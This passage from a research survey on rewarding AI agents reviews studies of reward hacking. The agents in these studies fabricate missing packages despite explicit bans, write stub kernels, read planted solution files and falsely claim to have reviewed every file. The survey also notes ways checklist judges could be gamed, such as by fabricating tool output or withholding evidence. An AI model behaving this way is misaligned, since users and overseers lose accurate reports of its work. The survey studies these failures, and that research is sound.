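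The clearest examples of training that produced stubs come from programmatic checks. Several teams have trained models to write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The first reward in *iCoder-27B* (2026) required the right numerical output and the presence of a kernel. The model learned to include kernels that did none of the requested computation. These passed because existing library code produced the output or because the test didn't detect that values had only been copied. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six similar shortcuts, including kernels that the program defines but never runs, and *Dr. Kernel* (2026) reports the same behaviour. Rewarding the presence of a kernel led models to write nominal ones, even when another check confirmed that the output was right. A rubric criterion such as "the agent wrote a script to remove duplicates"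 would have the same weakness if the judge didn't check that the script ran and removed them.

### Substitutes for missing software

The best evidence of agents making stubs comes from *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a report from Uppsala University. Like Advani's study of false success, it concerns released models, so it doesn't show how they learned this behaviour.

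Matter asked each agent to set up a code repository so that its tests would run, but the code needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. In one case, the package was on a company server that the agent couldn't reach. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a replacement for the package or changed the tests, so Matter counted every pass as a fabrication.

The first controlled experiments used SetupX, an existing system for this kind of work, with the model Qwen3.5 Plus. With no rule against replacements, all 16 runs fabricated the package. Matter then added a rule to the prompt that forbade writing, stubbing or mocking a missing package and required the agent to report that setup was impossible. Even so, 15 of 24 runs fabricated the package. Putting the rule in the repository's documentation had less effect: 21 of 24 runs fabricated the package, compared with all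 24 when the documentation contained neutral text. Many agents never opened the documentation file.

In a further test, the agents saw the documentation at the first step. The package was fabricated in 9 of 12 runs when the documentation contained the rule, and in all 12 when the rule was in the prompt instead. The 12 of 12 is hard to reconcile with the earlier 15 of 24, and suggests that results from small batches of runs can vary a lot.

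Some agents acknowledged the rule and then broke it. In one run, the agent noted twice that it wasn't allowed to make a replacement package and checked whether it could reach the real one. When it couldn't, it wrote the replacement anyway, calling this "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". In another, the agent restated the rule, including the instruction to report failure, and then decided in the same reply that it was only "providing the missing dependency that the project requires". Matter cautions that these logs record what the agents wrote before acting, which may not be why they acted.

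SetupX and Repo2Run mostly marked the fabricated setups as successful. Repo2Run checks only that the tests can be found and loaded. SetupX has separate agents that look for configuration problems, so its errors are more worrying.

Matter then built a simpler agent to compare countermeasures. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16, that fabricated the package:

| Countermeasure | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
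|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also names replacements | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that also names replacements, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct ban in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct ban and reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

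Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only countermeasure. The tool helped most when the agent also had a rule that named the forbidden behaviour. With the direct ban alone, the other 13 Qwen runs did not fabricate the package but continued until the 60-step limit. With the last countermeasure, 15 of its 16 runs ended with the agent reporting failure.

In SetupX, adding the same combination reduced fabrication from 15 of 16 runs to 7. It fell to zero once the agent took every action, including the report, through the model's built-in tool-calling format instead of writing it as text. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still fabricated the package after that change. Fabrication fell to zero only when Matter also replaced the original prompt, which heavily emphasized passing the tests, and removed a reminder about the tests that appeared after every step. Matter made these two changes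 together, so it isn't clear which one made the difference. It seems that an agent under enough pressure to pass a check can ignore a ban on faking the result.

The final comparison covers only two models and two impossible tasks. The labels depend only on whether the tests passed, so an agent that disclosed its replacement gets the same label as one that hid it. In the runs without a rule, a disclosed replacement would be closer to an honest placeholder than to a stub.

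Training on the test result would make the problem worse. Suppose that in a group of six attempts, the agent fabricates the package in five and reports in the sixth that setup is impossible. If the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise, the five fabrications get advantages of +0.45 and the honest report gets −2.24. A rubric could correct this by checking where the package came from and giving credit for a justified report of failure.

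### Copying a finished answer

An agent can also avoid the work by looking up the answer. The file it produces may then be correct, so even a perfect inspection would find nothing wrong. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how often released agents do this. For each of 89 command-line tasks, they placed a folder containing the official solution and the tests in the agent's workspace. File monitors recorded any access to these files, so the measurement didn't depend on a judge.

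Five agents attempted every task under five conditions, for a total of 2,225 attempts. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the agent accessed the planted files:

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told there may be a leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
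| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

More specific instructions nearly eliminated the behaviour in four of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed the files more often after a general warning than without one, and still did so in 16.3% of attempts when told not to read the folder. As in Matter's experiments, some agents reinterpreted the rule. One GLM-5.2 run executed files from the folder, and its reasoning then included the possibility that this was acceptable because the instruction mentioned only reading them.

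The column without a warning is weaker evidence of misconduct. Roth and colleagues say the folder's README tells agents not to explore the folder, but the text they print only explains what the folder contains. In one attempt without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. As the researchers argue, results with the general warning are a better guide to normal use, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't list every possible shortcut.

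All these rates are lower bounds, because the monitors detect only access to the planted files. The rates also don't measure a general tendency to cheat. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass the tests only by contradicting its instructions, the four models other than Gemini did so on 78% to 100% of tasks, but on another benchmark, EvilGenie, they took shortcuts on at most 2%. Of these four, GLM-5.2 had the highest rate in the planted-file tests and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

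A check of the final file can therefore catch a stub but not a copied answer. To detect copying, the judge also needs the trajectory or a record of which files the agent opened.

### Partial credit tied to evidence

Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, designed a progress score that tries to give credit only for work that the trajectory shows. They tested it mainly on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tool-using tasks in which some agents receive written guidance, called a skill. Each task comes with an official programmatic check. The method has six steps:

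1. People write general rules for what makes a good criterion. They do this once, not for each task.
2. A language model reads the task and the code of its official check, and writes a checklist. Every criterion must include an exact quotation from the task. If an official test covers the criterion, the model names that test.
3. A program confirms that each quotation appears in the task and that each named test exists. The checklist is then final, before anyone has seen a trajectory.
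4. A judge from a different model family reads the execution log and answers "yes", "no" or "abstain" for each criterion. Tool outputs and file contents count as evidence, but the agent's claims do not. The judge abstains if the log doesn't contain enough evidence to decide.
5. The basic score is the share of "yes" answers among the criteria that the judge decided.
6. A script can then add the official outcome. If the task passed, every criterion covered by an official test becomes a "yes". Whether it passed or failed, the outcome itself counts as one more criterion.

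In one sales-analysis task, three attempts met three, five and nine of the nine criteria, but all failed the official check. The last attempt's log supported all nine criteria, but the check rejected the saved file. The attempt's basic score was 9/9, or 1.0. Counting the failed check as a tenth, unmet criterion lowered the score to 9/10, or 0.9.

The quotations stop the checklist writer from inventing requirements, but they don't ensure that the checklist is complete. Under the rule against counting claims, attempt F should get no credit if the claim appears only in its final message. If F prints the claim from a script, it could still count because it comes back as tool output. Qin and colleagues warn that training could therefore teach an agent to fabricate tool outputs.

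Abstention is fair when the log is incomplete, but in training it would reward an agent for showing less evidence. Suppose an agent meets three of five criteria and displays only the evidence for those three. The judge abstains on the other two, and the basic score is 3/3. Qin and colleagues separately report the share of criteria that the judge decided, which would expose this, but a training reward based on the score alone would not reflect it. Counting each abstention as a "no" would remove the incentive, but would also penalise agents whose work the log doesn't show.

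### How well the score tracked success

Qin and colleagues compared their basic checklist score with an ordinary judge that gave each trajectory a single rating from 0 to 10. The checklist distinguished successful attempts from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.619 for the single rating, where 0.5 is chance. When both were compared on the same trajectories, they report a difference of 0.056, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.118. The checklist is probably better, but the result doesn't establish this. Even an AUROC of 0.689 is modest, since the checklist would fairly often rank a failed attempt above a successful one.

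Five annotators also compared pairs of attempts from a set of 96 trajectories, without seeing the scores or the official outcomes. The checklist matched their preferences 73.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the single rating. TICK, an earlier method for generating checklists, reached 69.1%, so much of the benefit may come from using a checklist for each task. When the score included the official outcome, agreement fell to 65.6%.

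The fall doesn't mean that adding the outcome made the score less accurate, because the annotators saw only the log and not the saved file. They gave failed attempts an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for successful ones, so people can apparently be misled by a good log too. The annotators' agreement with the checklist is evidence that it measures visible progress, but not that it detects stubs.

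In a more direct test, the researchers took criteria that the judge had accepted, replaced the deciding evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value, and ran the judge again. The judge changed its answer to "no" in 73.5% of 218 cases, abstained in 4.6%, and still accepted the criterion in 21.9%. It gave a score of 0 to four attempts in which the agent did no substantive work, which is reassuring, but an idle agent is easier to recognise than one that has produced a convincing form.

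The log limits what any such judge can do. On 100 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, the judge abstained on 42.1% of the criteria. Each issue had one successful and one failed attempt, and in 58 of the 74 pairs that could be compared, both attempts received the same basic score.

### Is 0.9 right for a failed task?

A score of 0.9 could reasonably describe the progress of an agent that did almost everything right and made one small mistake in the file that a person could fix quickly. A stub with a convincing log could also get 0.9, so the score doesn't show which of these happened. Official tests cover 82.3% of the method's criteria across SkillsBench. If the test that rejected the sales file covered one of the nine criteria the judge accepted, the judge was wrong to accept it, and the correct score would have been 8/10 or less.

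The size of the penalty is also arbitrary. If the judge accepts all $m$ criteria, a failed task still scores $m/(m+1)$, which is 0.8 with four criteria and 0.94 with fifteen. Splitting the same requirements into more criteria therefore reduces the penalty for failure.

The penalty would have no effect in some GRPO groups. The three sales attempts score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 with the official outcome, and 0.33, 0.56 and 1.0 without it. Adding the failed outcome multiplies every score by 0.9, so as a group they would get advantages of −1.07, −0.27 and +1.34 either way. If the best of the three were a stub, training would strongly reinforce it.

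Suppose a group of six attempts has one success at 1.0, a near miss at 0.9 and four other failures at 0.3. The success gets +1.57 and the near miss gets +1.25, so training reinforces a rejected file almost as strongly as an accepted one. *SWE-TRACE*'s rule, which caps failures at 0.3 when its weight on the tests is 0.7, would score the success at 1.0, the near miss at 0.3 and the other failures at 0.1. The success would then get +2.18 and the near miss +0.05. This rule seems better for training because it still ranks the failures but doesn't reward the near miss almost as much as the success.

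Even a score of 0.3 is too high for a proven stub. *iCoder-27B* argues that a graded penalty still pushes the model towards the shortcut, so it gives detected shortcuts zero, whatever the output. But when the developers first applied one such rule to every kernel task, it rejected valid solutions, because some tasks allowed the model to leave part of the work to existing code. They had to define a separate rule for each kind of task. A genuine attempt that narrowly fails may get the same verdicts as a stub, so treating them differently requires evidence about how the agent did the work.

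Qin and colleagues present their score as an evaluation tool and didn't train a policy on it. They advise against using it as a reward until someone has tested how reliable it remains when an agent learns to exploit it.

### Checks that recompute the result

A judge that reads only the agent's file may accept a figure because it looks plausible. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92% when the source rows give 78%. The report passes a check that the file exists, and it can pass a judge that gives one overall verdict. The paper's method recalculates the rate from the rows and returns a receipt with the verdict, such as "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail". The receipt also records whether the agent broke a requirement, the evidence was insufficient, or the check failed to run.

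The method builds a set of checks for each task. Three language models draft criteria from the task alone, then revise them after seeing a few attempts. Some criteria are pass-or-fail requirements, and others grade quality against written standards for "fail", "partial" and "full". Another component attaches a procedure to each criterion. The procedure is code where possible. Otherwise, a model must first locate the evidence and then judge it.

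A recomputing check can be wrong too, for instance if it reads the wrong column. So before using the checks, the system tests them on three kinds of example. For the shop report, these might be:

- a correct report, which the check should pass;
- the same report with one altered figure, which it should fail;
- a borderline report, such as one that rounds 77.6% to 78%.

Other language models label the examples without seeing the checks. When a check disagrees with a label, the system proposes a repair and accepts it only if it fixes at least one failure, breaks no previously correct example and leaves no example undecided. Feng and colleagues point out that a label may be wrong, in which case the system preserves the mistake as firmly as it would a correct label. The system also can't test a requirement that none of the models thought of.

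The finished checks stay fixed while the agent uses them. A critic runs up to three checks on the agent's first version and sends back the problems it finds, and the agent can revise its work twice. A panel of models then chooses between this revision and two other attempts. The researchers tried the method with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 50 office tasks from WorkBuddy Bench and 104 tasks from Claw-Eval. Each pair of figures below gives the mean score out of 100, then the percentage of tasks on which all three runs passed:

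| Output | WorkBuddy Bench Office | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 81.1, 45.0% | 89.4, 78.4% |
| Always the revised version | 81.1, 56.0% | 91.0, 87.5% |
| Version chosen by the panel | 82.2, 54.0% | 91.5, 83.7% |

The gains in mean score are small, though the gains in consistency are larger. Only the panel's 2-point gain in mean score on Claw-Eval is clearly more than chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from revising the work in response to specific failures, since always delivering the revision gave the most consistent results. The method uses many more model calls than a single attempt, and the researchers didn't compare it with using the same number of calls for extra attempts.

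They also report that the checks agreed with the benchmarks' own graders on 82.3% and 80.5% of pairs of outputs. This measure is generous because it counts ties as agreement, so a set of checks that gave every output the same score would reach 100%. The system may also have had access to some of these outputs while building the checks.

Feng and colleagues never updated the agent's weights, so their results show that recomputed checks can guide revisions but don't show that the checks are safe to use as a training reward. A policy trained against fixed checks would have thousands of attempts to find what the checks leave out. In the shop report, a check on the completion rate would catch H's invented figure, but H could still fill the report's other sections with general text if no check covered their content.

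### Judges that open the files

Some criteria can't be reduced to a calculation, so a judge may have to inspect the agent's work directly. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps, using 516 trajectories from 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, and office software. For all but the web research tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the computer's final state, which the judge could explore with tools.

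Both models tested were more accurate judges when they had tools. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5-mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5-mini improved especially on presentations, from 45.1 to 76.3, which makes sense because a log of clicks contains little information about how a finished slide looks.

These scores are still not high. The file and database tasks have roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so a judge that accepted everything would score about 67 on them. GPT-5-mini with tools scored 67.5 on the file tasks and 67.3 on the database tasks, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored around 73 on both. Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored 75.1 overall, higher than GPT-5-mini with them, so a stronger model can also make up for a lack of tools.

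Shi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 judged more accurately when it could take more turns to investigate. Increasing reasoning effort helped less consistently, as GPT-5-mini's score rose from 72.4 at low effort to 76.0 at medium, then fell to 73.8 at high. For stubs, letting the judge open more files and run more code would therefore probably help more than having it reason longer about the log. However, Shi and colleagues don't report results for stubs separately, and none of the agents in their benchmark had trained against the judges.

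## Declaring a task finished too early

Suppose an agent working on the shop report has 2,000 orders to check for duplicates. It compares 500, finds no duplicates and writes the report. Its final message could say that it compared only 500 orders, leave the number out, or overclaim by saying that it compared all 2,000.

The saved report is identical in all three attempts, so a judge that reads only the report gives them the same score. The manager, however, can ask the agent to continue if it admits the gap. If the agent says nothing, she will probably assume that it finished, and if it falsely claims to have finished, she has a reason not to check. Stopping early is sometimes reasonable, for example when the agent runs out of steps or a sample is enough, but the manager still needs to know that the work is incomplete.

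### When a false claim pays

A simple calculation shows when a reward favours claiming work over doing it. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. Let $w$ be the weight of one criterion, $p$ the chance that real work earns it, $c$ the cost of the work in units of reward, and $f$ the chance that the judge credits a bare claim. Doing the work is worth $wp - c$ on average, and the claim is worth $wf$. The claim is therefore worth more when

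$$f > p - \frac{c}{w}$$

If $w$ is 0.2, $p$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.06, the work is worth 0.06 and the threshold is 0.3. If the judge credits 40% of bare claims, a bare claim is worth 0.08, more than the work. Real judges can also be lenient. The weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' science experiment accepted roughly 28% of unmet criteria, though it was grading written answers rather than claims about work.

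Most reward formulas have no explicit term for $c$, but it can come from a length penalty, a rule that favours short runs, or a step limit that leaves less time for other criteria. If $c = 0$, the threshold rises to $p$, which is 0.6 in this example. Hard criteria have the lowest thresholds. If real work succeeds only 10% of the time, claiming success without doing the work earns more reward on average once the judge credits more than 10% of such claims, even when $c = 0$.

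A penalty for false claims raises the threshold. Suppose the judge deducts $d$ whenever it rejects a claim. The claim is then worth $wf - (1-f)d$, which is more than the work is worth when

$$f > \frac{wp - c + d}{w + d}$$

An agent that has already failed has a different choice, between claiming success and admitting failure. If an admission earns nothing, claiming pays when $f$ is greater than $d/(w+d)$. With the same numbers as before, the thresholds are:

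| Penalty $d$ | Claiming beats working when $f$ is above | Claiming beats admitting when $f$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Without a penalty, if there is any chance of fooling the judge, an agent scores higher on average by falsely claiming to have finished than by admitting that it hasn't. But a large penalty can do harm if the judge makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly penalises 10% of the attempts in which the agent did the work, a penalty of 0.6 lowers the average score for doing the work by 0.06, which cancels everything the agent gains by working.

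Training can favour false claims even if the agent never calculates whether they pay off, because it reinforces whatever the better-scoring attempts contain. Suppose all six attempts in a group meet the same three of the shop's five criteria and stop before removing the duplicates. Two admit this, two don't mention it, and two claim to have removed them. The judge believes one of the claims, so that attempt scores 0.8 and gets an advantage of +2.24, while the other five score 0.6 and get −0.45 each. Together the two claims get +1.79 and the two admissions get −0.89, so training moves the policy towards claiming even though the judge rejected one of the two claims. With a penalty of 0.2 for a rejected claim, the two claims would get +1.73 and −1.73 and the other attempts would get 0, which is the break-even point in the table.

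A policy also has to try a behaviour before training can reinforce it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained models on games in which a familiar tool usually worked but the agent sometimes had to switch to another. Where switching succeeded often enough, training closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the untrained model and the best possible policy on new problems. Where successful switches were rare, training strengthened the model's original preference instead. Likewise, if an agent always stops at the first plausible point, training may never reinforce continuing, even when continuing would have earned more.

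### Reviews of files that agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduced OverclaimBench in September 2026 to measure in detail how agents report unfinished work. Like Advani's study, it tests released models and can't show what taught them to overclaim. Advani's false-success rates concern failed tasks, whereas OverclaimBench checks whether the agent did the work it reports, whatever the result.

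The benchmark has five file-review tasks. Three are code reviews: a security audit, a check of cloud infrastructure, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next two weeks of work from 519 documents. Nothing prevents the agent from finishing, since all the files in a task fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of every proprietary model in the study. The prompts ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review and don't pressure it to claim completeness.

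Code determines which files the agent read. A file counts as touched if at least one line that appears in no other file reached the agent or its subagents through a tool's output. If the agent missed any files, a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the agent's final message, its saved report, and the list of touched files, then decides whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or claimed a complete review.

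Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and said the main gap in its findings was 113 proofs it had not read. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, but it never opened 85 of them and didn't say so. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full.

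Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% claimed a complete review and another 27.5% left the gap out, so 80.4% were misleading. The table gives percentages for six of the models. The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs:

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a complete review |
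|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 0 | 59.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0 | 24.5 | 1.9 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 5.1 | 37.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.0 | 3.8 | 39.7 | 56.4 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0 | 24.4 | 65.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 73.7 |
| All twelve | 32.1 | 19.6 | 27.5 | 52.8 |

Grok-4.6 admitted the gap in only about a quarter of its incomplete reviews, the same share as Fable 5, although it would look far more honest than the others if only explicit claims were counted. Penalizing only false statements in training could push agents to leave such gaps unmentioned.

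The judge assessed each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of these runs. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but the judge only had to interpret the agent's words, because code had already established which files the agent read.

The 67.9% is not a general estimate of how often agents stop early. The researchers made the file collections large and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Some tasks asked for a one-page brief on the most important risks, which a competent person might write without opening every file. This makes an incomplete review more defensible, but it doesn't excuse a claim to have read everything. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines, but the measure doesn't count a claim of a full review in those runs as an overclaim.

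The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% that agents missed after touching every file. The claim didn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Their rate was higher partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where defects were harder to find.

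### Delegating the reading

Reading hundreds of files is tedious, so one remedy is to split the work. The researchers ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring the agent to use subagents in half of the runs and forbidding it in the other half:

| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
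| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation clearly improved the work. It also reduced the number of misleading reviews from 276 to 183, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The share in the last row rose mostly because the Claude models went from 65% to 88%, while the GPT models were already at about 95%. The incomplete reviews in the two columns aren't directly comparable, since delegation may have completed the easier ones and left a harder set. A coordinating agent may also assume that its subagents read everything. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

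A reward that compared only the average quality of the reviews would reasonably favour delegation, but it wouldn't train the agent to report the remaining gaps.

### Ordinary coding sessions

Misleading reports are much rarer in everyday use, at least in their severe forms. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from the research organisation Transluce, which carried out the study and contributed sessions from its own use of coding agents. A language-model judge looked for overselling, which includes declaring incomplete work done, overstating certainty and concealing errors. In one session, an agent failed to convert a test, deleted it, and said it had converted the tests.

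The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. The study's headline figure of around 2% is for SWE-chat alone, and pooling the two sources gives about 1%. Zhang points out that even a low rate means many incidents when agents write so much code.

Part of the gap between Zhang's figures and OverclaimBench's comes from their different denominators. OverclaimBench's 80.4% is a share of incomplete reviews. Misleading reviews made up 54.6% of all runs, and explicit false claims 35.9%. Zhang's figures cover all sessions, including those in which the agent finished the task and had no unfinished work to misreport.

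The standard for severity accounts for more of it. A session counts as severe only if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into use. An agent that skipped 15 of 100 files but claimed to have read them all would count in OverclaimBench but might not meet that standard. The Transluce team also designed its judge to avoid false alarms in severe cases, which may have made it miss some real ones.

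The tasks probably matter too. OverclaimBench selects long reviews in which skipping files is tempting, while many ordinary requests are small enough that an agent can easily finish them. In ordinary use, a user may also be watching and ask for the rest. The measurements differ as well, since OverclaimBench uses code to check exactly which files the agent opened, whereas Zhang's judge had to find a contradiction in a transcript. So the two results are compatible. The low figure is a better guide to how often users encounter flagrant cases, while the high figure is a better guide to what happens when an agent leaves a long review unfinished.

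*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up about 23% of misaligned episodes. That is a share of the episodes in which something went wrong, so it can't be compared with either earlier study's rate per session or run.

### Whether newer models cheat less

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, TechRadar, 6 December 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat far less than others on complex tasks. The report appears to be the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI evaluation company Gray Swan. One of its 17 benchmarks measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

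Cheating rates differ widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 14.1% for the older Opus 5. The estimates are quite uncertain, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but not enough to change the overall pattern of large differences between models.

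These scores probably don't measure false claims of completion. According to Faisal, the benchmark counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. An agent that reads half the files and announces a full review does none of these things, unless the scenario counts the announcement as fooling the scorer.

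Opus 5's results are a reason not to read too much into a cheating score. It cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs but falsely claimed a complete review in 36% of its OverclaimBench runs. The tasks are different, so these rates don't contradict each other. OverclaimBench's published results don't include Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6.2 models. These models may well overclaim less than their predecessors, but the drop in cheating is only indirect evidence of that.

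### Does training cause it?

Ryan Greenblatt named this behaviour apparent-success-seeking in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), and both OverclaimBench and the Transluce study adopted the term. Agents oversell incomplete work and leave a false impression of success, as if they were trying to look successful rather than to succeed or be honest. This behaviour is consistent with a training process that rewards appearances, but it isn't enough on its own to show that such a process caused it.

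The most direct account of a cause comes from OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that appeared successful. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its explanation carries more weight than an outsider's guess, but it is not a controlled comparison.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer to a controlled test. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's preference more often. This is good evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to what it believes the grader wants. But it comes from one run, and the experiment didn't measure whether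 later versions were also more likely to stop work early or overclaim.

False claims could also spread as a side effect of training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO to train a very simple policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. The researchers gave some actions an extra trait that did not affect the reward. Training made the trait more common when it was correlated with good actions and rarer when it was correlated with bad ones. The changes followed the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads when it is correlated with reproductive success.

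A claim of completion could be such a trait even if the judge never makes a mistake, because successful attempts usually end with one. The policy could in principle learn to claim completion only after finishing. But if an unfinished attempt gets the same score whether it ends with a claim of completion or an admission that work remains, the reward doesn't train the policy to do so.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a mathematical framework for how traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The theory might also apply to confident endings, which would work across many environments if judges in many kinds of task gave credit for them. The paper did not measure this.

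*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* considers a related possibility, known as goal misgeneralization. If training tasks are so short that the agent always does the work it reports, an agent that learned to finish tasks would behave the same as one that learned to report finishing them. They would differ only later, on a task long enough that finishing takes a lot of effort. A stricter judge would have made no difference, because no judge gave undeserved credit during training. Training would need longer tasks, in which some attempts do stop early.

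METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. The calculation above predicts this, since hard tasks have a lower $p$ and usually a higher $c$. But agents also have more failures to conceal on hard tasks, which could also explain the finding.

### Other explanations

Models might have learned to overclaim before any reinforcement learning. People usually write about a review after they have finished it, so the text that models learn from probably contains many statements such as "I reviewed all the files" and few exact accounts of what the writer skipped. A model that imitates this text would overclaim even without an incentive. The studies above don't test this. A fairly direct test would be to give the same reviews to versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning. If the earlier version overclaimed just as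 often, the rewards would be a poor explanation.

Some of OverclaimBench's results suggest that agents rely on what they expect to see. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. When it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly, apparently without noticing, and reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. An agent reviewing its own work could make the same mistake by describing how such a review normally goes.

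Limits on effort explain why an agent stops early better than they explain why it claims to have finished. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen et al., 2025) found that agents trained on short tasks can stop too soon even when they have more time, and other work has found that agents leave part of their tool-call budget unused. A developer might also prefer shorter runs because they cost less. But an agent that stops early can still mention the files it skipped, and the models did admit gaps in 152 OverclaimBench runs.

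An agent could also lose track of what it has read, particularly in a long session. That might explain why an agent claimed to have read 519 documents when it had read 510, but it doesn't explain well the case of the agent that opened one proof out of 240. If miscounting were the main cause, false claims would probably be more common among runs that nearly finished. But runs that had covered less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as runs that had covered nearly all of it.

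Comparing released models from different developers offers another clue, but it can't isolate the effect of the reward. *why do models task game*, an Alignment Forum post, studied coding agents, mainly DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one task, the agent has to make a dashboard chart load in under 150 milliseconds without spoiling its appearance. The automatic checks on submitted code test neither requirement, so an agent can miss one and still mark the work as ready for review. The post suggests that a model's rates of bad behaviour may be correlated across tasks because of a general propensity to mislead, but notes that the developer's priorities could be a common cause. A developer that puts more effort into honest reporting might also choose better judges, better data and different instructions.

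Rewards therefore seem likely to contribute to false claims, given OpenAI's account of o3 and the experiment on its training run. How much they contribute to unfinished reviews in current agents is unclear. The explanations are also compatible. A model could learn the wording from human text and learn to stop early from short tasks, and a lenient judge could then reinforce both habits.

### Rewarding an honest ending

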